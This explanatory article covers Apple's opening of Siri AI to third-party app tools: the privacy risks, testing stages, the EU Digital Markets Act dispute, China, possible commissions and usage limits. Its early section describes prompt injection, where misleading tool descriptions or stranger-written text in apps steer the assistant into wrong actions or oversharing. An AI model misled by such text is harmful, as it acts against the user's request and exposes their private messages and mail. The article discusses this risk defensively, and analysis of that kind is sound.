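Siri AI needs a great deal of personal information to be useful across apps. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes this as data that Apple has "walled off for years". Opening Siri AI to every app lets many more companies supply text and actions to a model that may also be using someone's messages and mail.

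A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. A misleading tool description could make Siri AI choose the wrong action or share more personal information than the task requires. A careless developer could cause this as easily as a hostile one, for example by describing a restaurant's booking tool as suitable for anything to do with food. An honest developer's app can also contain text from strangers, such as product reviews or shared notes. Security specialists call it **prompt injection** when such text steers a model away from what the user asked for.

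Researchers have shown that text in third-party tools and skills can change what other AI assistants do, and no AI company has found a complete fix. Siri AI uses different models and has different limits, so those experiments don't show how often it would be misled, but they make it unwise to rely on the model alone to detect a problem.

Several of the checks protect people better from Siri AI's mistakes than from a dishonest developer. The developer of a custom tool writes the confirmation question, chooses the authentication setting and decides what the code does after the customer says yes. If Siri AI misunderstands "order" and tries to buy a kettle, an honest shop's confirmation question lets the customer stop the purchase. A dishonest shop could leave the question out, or word it to hide what the customer is agreeing to.

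If an app is dishonest, people depend more on checks its developer doesn't control. People choose whether to install the app and, if Siri AI asks, whether to let Siri AI use it. App Review may keep it out of the App Store. Siri AI has access to an app's custom tools only in certain situations, such as when the person names the app, so a torch app that someone installed and forgot can't offer its tools during every conversation. People have the least protection when a search result makes the tools available, because they may not have chosen the app for that request.

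Private Cloud Compute protects requests while the servers handle them, but it doesn't protect against false tool descriptions.

App Intents still gives an app much less access than Full Disk Access, which people can grant to apps on the Mac. Apple provides Full Disk Access mainly for backup apps, and it lets an app read files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple says that some developers use this access in ways that could put people at risk, and that the danger will grow as AI agents become more capable. It plans to require "very explicit user action" to grant this access.

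With App Intents, Siri AI reads the personal information and gives the app only the inputs for an action. When someone records a watering, Leafbook receives a plant, an amount and perhaps a date, so it can receive little private information. A tool that accepts free text and sends it to a company's server can pass on much more. Developers can reduce the risk by asking for narrow inputs, such as a delivery date instead of a general note.

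A developer can use a skill to guide Siri AI through several actions, but it is unknown whether Siri AI confines the skill to the tools of its own app. If it does, a bad skill in Leafbook could at worst damage the plants' records. If it doesn't, the same skill might influence what Siri AI does with Mail or Messages, and the confirmation rules in those apps would matter more than anything in Leafbook.

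## What "all developers" covers

Apple titled its November announcement "Siri AI is now open to all developers". On 11 November, Tsai repeated the phrase in the title of a blog post but put quotation marks around "All", without explaining them. The post contains only extracts from Apple's note and from other people's reactions, so Tsai's doubt shows only in the quotation marks and the choice of reactions.

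The first reaction is from Rui Carmo, who writes the blog Tao of Mac. Carmo sees no "glimmer of hope of using Siri AI on iOS in the EU" and found the announcement "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous". Tsai also filed the post under "European Union" and linked to an earlier post called "No Siri AI in EU", so the quotation marks probably refer at least partly to Europe.

Most of the other reactions are enthusiastic. Greg Pierce thinks the change "sounds amazing". Anders Borum is "extremely happy" with it and credits Apple with doing "the obvious (if hard) thing" by letting Siri AI call app intents as tools. Borum also asks for a way to offer some actions only to Siri AI, which is a request for a refinement rather than a complaint about access. Steve Troughton-Smith writes that Apple built exactly what he was looking for.

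These developers are discussing what they can write, while Carmo is discussing what people in the EU can use. Both can be right, because "open to all developers" can mean at least four things.

| Possible meaning | Position in early December 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can build an integration | Largely true | The developer needs Apple's test software and a supported device; in the EU, that means a Mac or Vision Pro |
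| Any kind of app qualifies | True, as far as Apple has said | Apple hasn't published the final terms |
| The developer can distribute the integration | Not yet | Only the developer's own devices and internal testers can have it; App Store submissions open in spring 2027 |
| The developer's customers can use it | Only some of them, once it is released | Device, language, age and region |

### Building an integration

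To build and test an integration, a developer needs the 27.3 betas, a Mac that runs Xcode, and a device that supports Apple Intelligence. In June, Apple offered Siri AI for testing through the Apple Developer Program, according to the text reproduced in MacTrast's *Apple Unveils All-New Siri AI, Powered by Next-Generation Apple Intelligence*. Membership costs $99 a year in the United States, and developers need it to release an app in the App Store anyway.

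Adding Siri support to an app can take little code. Gadget Hacks' *Apple Siri App Integration iOS 27 Faces Developer Fee Uncertainty* describes how the developer Blake Crosley added it to a water-tracking app with one 80-line file and three set phrases. Eleven weeks later, Crosley was using Siri on an Apple Watch to record drinks. Custom tools, which didn't exist then, need more testing, but a single developer can still build one.

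Nor does Apple reserve the preview for large companies or chosen partners, and developers don't seem to need a new entitlement.

The claim about kinds of app is also accurate. Schemas are now optional, and the passages that Tsai and Viticci quote from Apple's note don't exclude any category. Some apps will benefit much less than others, though. For instance, the hiking app's tools won't work without a signal. An app for young children can have tools, but its main users can't use Siri AI. The Developer Preview doesn't include the watchOS 27.3 beta, so apps that people use mainly on Apple Watch have to wait.

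Apple could still exclude some kinds of app when it publishes its terms. So far, it hasn't said that it will.

### From a developer's own phone to the App Store

An app normally reaches more people in stages, and Apple controls each stage through the app's code signature. The developer first signs a build (one compiled version of the app) for development, which lets it run only on devices the developer has registered with Apple. Leafbook's developer can already test a build with the watering tool on a registered phone.

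The next stage is TestFlight, Apple's service for trying unfinished apps. It has two kinds of testers:

- Internal testers belong to the developer's own team in App Store Connect, the website where developers manage their apps. An app can have up to 100 of them.
- External testers can be anyone the developer invites, including ordinary customers. An app can have up to 10,000, and Apple reviews the app before they get it.

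For now, Apple allows the new integrations only in development builds and for internal testers. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) also reports that internal testing is available now.

This restriction affects the quality of the tests as well as the number of testers. Leafbook's developer and a few colleagues know that the action is called "Log a Watering" and will tend to use those words. Customers won't, and might instead say that they've "given the fern a drink" or ask Siri AI to "sort out the one by the sink". The developer could collect hundreds of such requests from external testers and use them to improve the tool's description before release, but has to invent them when the only testers are internal. The restriction probably also helps explain why nobody has published figures on how reliably custom tools work.

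Apple hasn't given exact dates for the remaining steps. It expects customers to get the first integrations within a few months and App Store submissions to begin in spring (autumn in the Southern Hemisphere), according to EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026).

The finished version of iOS 27.3 will probably arrive earlier. If it comes in January, as Voorhees expects based on Apple's past releases, people will have iOS 27.3 for several weeks or months without custom tools from other companies. They should be able to ask Siri AI to use the new actions in Apple's apps. But a request to record half a litre of water in Leafbook will still fail unless Leafbook has an App Shortcut for it, and users may blame the developer.

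Developers will also have to release ordinary updates during those months. If Leafbook has a serious bug in February, its developer presumably has to send Apple a version without the watering tool, then put the tool back for testing. It is unknown whether Apple would reject an app submitted with a tool too early or accept it and leave the tool inactive.

Apps like Walk Mate already add content to the Spotlight index without a schema. It's also unclear from the published accounts whether Apple will let Siri AI bring up this content as soon as people install the update, or only for apps submitted from the spring onwards.

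Developers whose apps fit a schema don't have to wait. They have been able to release an integration for reminders or messages since iOS 27 came out in September. The delay therefore mainly affects the newcomers that the November announcement was meant to include.

### Which customers can use it

Even after an integration is in the App Store, customers can use it only if they have access to Siri AI. The conditions for access are the same as for the rest of Siri AI, so developers can't remove them by improving their tools.

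The customer first needs a supported device. Many people with older iPhones can install the latest version of Leafbook on iOS 27 but can't use Siri AI, which requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer.

The device must also be set to English or one of the five languages that Apple added on 26 October (EconoTimes gives the date). The developer preview works in all six, according to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026). One of them is French, which is good news for app makers in Quebec. Quintet mentions French in the first line of a report for Canadian readers.

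Apple's June text lists 16 languages for Apple Intelligence as a whole, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Siri AI doesn't support ten of them, including German, Italian, Dutch and both forms of Chinese. Someone who uses Apple's writing tools in German therefore can't assume they can give Leafbook an instruction in German.

Radar Digital reports that children under 13 can't use Siri AI. A youth basketball coach could use it to add Maya to the Tigers, but if Maya is eleven, she couldn't use it to look up the team's plays. The age limit matters most to makers of children's games and school apps, who may build tools for parents and teachers instead, or build none.

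The table applies these conditions to Leafbook, assuming its watering tool has reached the App Store and Apple hasn't changed the rules by then.

| Customer | Can they use the tool? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An adult in Montreal with an iPhone 16 set to French | Yes | All the conditions are met |
| An adult in Montreal with an iPhone 14 | No | The phone doesn't support Siri AI |
| A ten-year-old in Chicago with an iPhone 16 | No | The child is under 13 |
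| An adult in Madrid with an iPhone 16 set to Spanish | No | Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU |
| An adult in Madrid with a Mac set to Spanish | Yes, if Leafbook has a Mac version | Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU |
| An adult in Berlin with a Mac set to German | No | Siri AI doesn't support German |
| An adult in Chicago using only an Apple Watch | Unknown | The preview doesn't include watchOS |

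The two customers in Madrid differ only in their device. The device matters because of a dispute between Apple and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which enforces the law at issue.

### The dispute over iPhones in the EU

Apple announced on 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, that iPhones and iPads in the EU wouldn't get it with the version 27 systems. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to keep the largest digital platforms open to competition. Apple says that regulators accepted none of the solutions it proposed over several months of talks. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, points out that Apple also held back its first Apple Intelligence features from EU iPhones in 2024. Apple released them there the following spring.

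The DMA applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" for particular services. Apple's are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the same operating system features that its own products use. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains this rule and lists fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law, or 20% for repeated violations.

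Apple therefore has to give rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude equivalent access, with the user's consent, if it lets Siri AI use messages, the screen and other apps on EU iPhones. A Leafbook user could then presumably choose ChatGPT instead of Siri AI to record a watering.

Google faces the same rule on Android, and in April 2026 the Commission proposed measures for it that would let competing AI services send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. Apple wants apps to offer Siri AI very similar actions. The proposal doesn't bind Apple, but it gives a good idea of how the Commission interprets Article 6(7) for assistants.

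Apple objects that the Commission's interpretation would be dangerous because it would give any competing assistant the same deep access to messages, purchases, files and other apps, without the privacy and security protections that Apple considers essential (Quartz, 2026). Someone could then choose an assistant from a careless company and expose years of private messages to that company.

Apple proposed a compromise called the Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between rival assistants and the iPhone. It was designed to give those assistants abilities comparable to Siri AI's without letting them reach everything directly. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that the plan would have limited the data assistants could access. Apple wanted to introduce the system over 18 months.

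The Commission rejects Apple's account, saying that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching new products in the EU and that the decision not to launch Siri AI there was "Apple's only". According to the Commission, Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law and instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. PYMNTS quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying of the exemption, "That's not an option." Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a solution that met essential EU privacy and security standards.

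Apple and the Commission may be describing the same 18-month period, in which Siri AI would have been available while its rivals waited for the Trusted System Agent. Apple could call this a gradual introduction, and the Commission could call it an exemption. The Commission worries that such a head start would strengthen Apple's position in a market that is still developing. People who had used Siri AI with all their apps for 18 months might see little reason to try another assistant once it got the same access.

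This account is a reconstruction because Apple's proposal isn't public. Someone filed an EU freedom of information request for Apple's correspondence with the Commission and notes of meetings about the Trusted System Agent. The Commission's competition department refused the request, according to AsktheEU's *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Apple's plan would have worked or how seriously the Commission considered it.

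On the narrow legal question, the Commission has the better argument. The DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, and Apple could launch it if it gave rivals equivalent access. But that is a large condition, because Apple would have to open some of the most private parts of the iPhone to companies whose systems it doesn't control, while prompt injection remains unsolved. Lefebvre (2026) also notes in *Siri AI en Europe* that Apple's argument starts from a real legal obligation.

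The Commission says the law allows gatekeepers to take measures to protect the integrity of their systems, provided these are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. The difficult questions are how much Apple may restrict a rival assistant without denying it a fair chance, and whether Siri AI must accept the same restrictions.

Relations seemed to improve over the summer. Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, discussed the matter in a video call on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the call as "constructive". But by mid-August Apple still had no clear timetable, according to Lefebvre, and Siri AI launched elsewhere in September.

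Radar Digital's report of 4 November says the talks are continuing but again gives no date. The Commission also says it will keep discussing a safe and compliant solution with Apple. No agreement was public by early December 2026, six months after Apple announced the delay. Apple could still reach one before App Store submissions open in the spring, but developers with mainly European customers can't plan on it.

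### What a developer in the EU can test

Siri AI is available in the EU on the Mac and Vision Pro because the Commission hasn't designated macOS or visionOS under the DMA. The Commission hasn't designated watchOS either, but Siri AI is unavailable on the Apple Watch in the EU, probably because the Watch depends on a paired iPhone for these features and that iPhone doesn't have Siri AI.

Apple's EU block also applies to developers' own devices. In June, Tsai noted in *Apple Blocks Siri AI in EU on iOS 27 and iPadOS 27* that developers in the EU couldn't test the new features on iOS, iPadOS or watchOS. The reports on the November preview don't mention any change. A developer who installs the iOS 27.3 beta on an iPhone in Lisbon therefore gets the new code for declaring tools, but not the assistant that calls them.

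If Leafbook's developer lives in the EU and has a Mac version of the app, they can still do much of the work. On the macOS 27.3 beta, the developer can mark the watering action as a tool, ask Siri AI to record half a litre, and check whether it chooses the right action and the right fern. They can test the holiday skill and the searchable plants the same way. Much of what they learn should carry over to the iPhone, because apps can share most of their App Intents code between the two platforms.

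The Mac is a poor substitute for the iPhone in some situations, however. A ride-sharing company wants to know whether a passenger standing in the rain can say "change the ride address" while the Live Activity is on the lock screen. A running app needs to work for someone who is out of breath and can't look at the display. Ordinary screens differ too. An iPhone app may show one plant where the Mac version shows a list, which affects what people mean by "this one".

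Language also limits testing. A developer in Berlin can test on a Mac in English but not in German. This would show whether the tool works in principle, but not how Siri AI handles the sentences most of the app's customers would use.

The developer can still use the iPhone to test anything that doesn't depend on Siri AI, such as running the watering action from the Shortcuts app and checking that it updates the right plant. App Shortcuts with set phrases also predate Siri AI. To test features that do depend on Siri AI, a company can ask a colleague outside the EU to join its team as an internal tester. A large courier firm can easily do this, but a solo developer in Porto may not know anybody suitable.

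It is unknown exactly how Apple decides that a device is in the EU. During the first Apple Intelligence delay, Apple looked at both the device's location and the country of the person's Apple account, so visitors from the United States could keep using the features. Apple may apply the same test to Siri AI, but that is too uncertain to justify a developer buying an iPhone abroad.

The restriction applies to an app's users, not its developer. A developer in Porto can release Leafbook in the United States, and customers there will be able to use the watering tool. An American company that runs a food delivery service in Paris can build and test the integration at home, but its customers in Paris won't be able to order dinner with it on their iPhones.

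This makes the EU limit much more serious for some apps than for others. Leafbook can find plant owners anywhere, but a restaurant in Madrid, a tram company in Vienna or a pharmacy chain in Warsaw needs local customers. Apple's examples of checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order are mostly local services that people use on their phones. The announcement therefore means least for those services in the EU, which makes Carmo's irritation easy to understand.

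### China

Siri AI isn't available in China either, but for a different reason. In *Apple відклала запуск Siri AI для iPhone та iPad у ЄС*, a Ukrainian report from June, Стецюк says the new Siri and Apple Intelligence features must first go through local regulatory procedures. The report covers Apple Intelligence as a whole, so a Mac exception like the EU's seems unlikely.

Gadget Hacks reports that Apple can't simply use its own models in China, where strict rules govern data and AI, and that it was negotiating with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as local partners, but those companies were moving slowly. Going without Tencent would be awkward because it also runs WeChat, which many people in China use to chat, pay and order things. If WeChat didn't offer its actions to Siri AI, the assistant would miss a large part of what people do on their phones there.

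None of the November reports announces a launch in China, and Siri AI's six languages still don't include Chinese. A developer in Shanghai can follow Apple's documentation and write an integration for customers abroad, but it is unknown whether Apple lets developers test Siri AI on devices in mainland China.

### Terms and possible commissions

Apple opened the preview before publishing the terms and usage policies it has promised. Developers are therefore designing integrations without knowing all the rules that will apply at submission.

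The largest worry before the June conference was commissions. According to Gadget Hacks, Apple had reportedly told some partners that it wouldn't charge any in the early stages of Siri integration, but it hadn't ruled them out for later. Some of the world's largest app companies could easily manage the programming but hesitated because they didn't want to help build a service and then pay for the customers it brought them.

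The concern arises from how App Store commissions work. Apple charges a commission, generally 15% or 30%, on digital purchases such as subscriptions and extra lives in a game, but not on physical goods and services. A coffee shop therefore owes Apple nothing when a customer orders through its iPhone app. If Apple took a share of orders placed through Siri AI, the shop could owe a commission when a customer ordered the same coffee that way.

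The second worry was losing contact with customers. Someone who tells Siri AI to order the usual coffee may see only a picture, a price and a request for confirmation, and miss the new blends, loyalty points and kettle offer shown in the coffee shop's app. The shop gets the order but has fewer chances to sell anything else, and a competitor with a plainer app and a well-described tool may do just as well.

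But a small shop that can't persuade people to open its app every week might gain orders from customers who find it easier to ask Siri. Apple takes this view in its November note. No figures are available yet on whether Siri AI brings in new orders or only moves existing ones.

The reports about commissions deserve some caution, because Gadget Hacks was summarising other outlets and the central claim concerns private conversations between Apple and unnamed partners. Gadget Hacks also passes on one analyst's suggestion, which it labels as interpretation, that Apple might cover the cost of ordinary use and charge developers who generate a lot of traffic. Apple hasn't publicly announced a commission on Siri AI actions, but it also hasn't promised never to charge one. Gadget Hacks says such a promise would probably have won over the large developers.

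Anders Borum and other independent developers quoted by Tsai don't mention commissions. They may have less to lose, because recording that a plant was watered produces no revenue to take a commission from, whereas a company that handles thousands of taxi rides an hour would notice even a small fee.

### Daily limits and paid access

Radar Digital reports that Apple intends to charge for expanded access to some Siri AI and Apple Intelligence features that use cloud processing. These features have daily limits, which depend on how complex the requests are, how busy the servers are and other operational factors. Apple hasn't published a fixed number of requests, nor has it announced a price, allowance or starting date for the expanded access.

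Radar Digital attributes this to Apple but paraphrases it, so the report doesn't show how firmly Apple committed itself. Cult of Mac's account of the June announcements is closer to the source and says "iCloud+ users will have additional access." iCloud+ is Apple's paid storage subscription. The line suggests that Apple had planned since June to give paying customers more, and didn't add the limits in November for other companies' apps. It doesn't establish whether the paid access Radar Digital mentions will be part of iCloud+ or a separate subscription.

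In both accounts, the person using Siri AI seems to be the one who pays, whereas a commission would come out of the developer's income. Developers could still be affected, because custom tools run through Private Cloud Compute and so may count towards a daily limit, though Apple's engineers left open whose limit it would be.

Suppose a Leafbook user spends the morning asking Siri AI to plan a holiday, compare hotels and rewrite emails. If that uses up the day's allowance, the watering tool might not work that evening, even for a request as small as recording half a litre of water. Leafbook's developer couldn't prevent this. The best precaution would be to keep the ordinary button in the app, and perhaps the App Shortcut too, though it is unknown whether a set phrase would still work after the user reached the limit.
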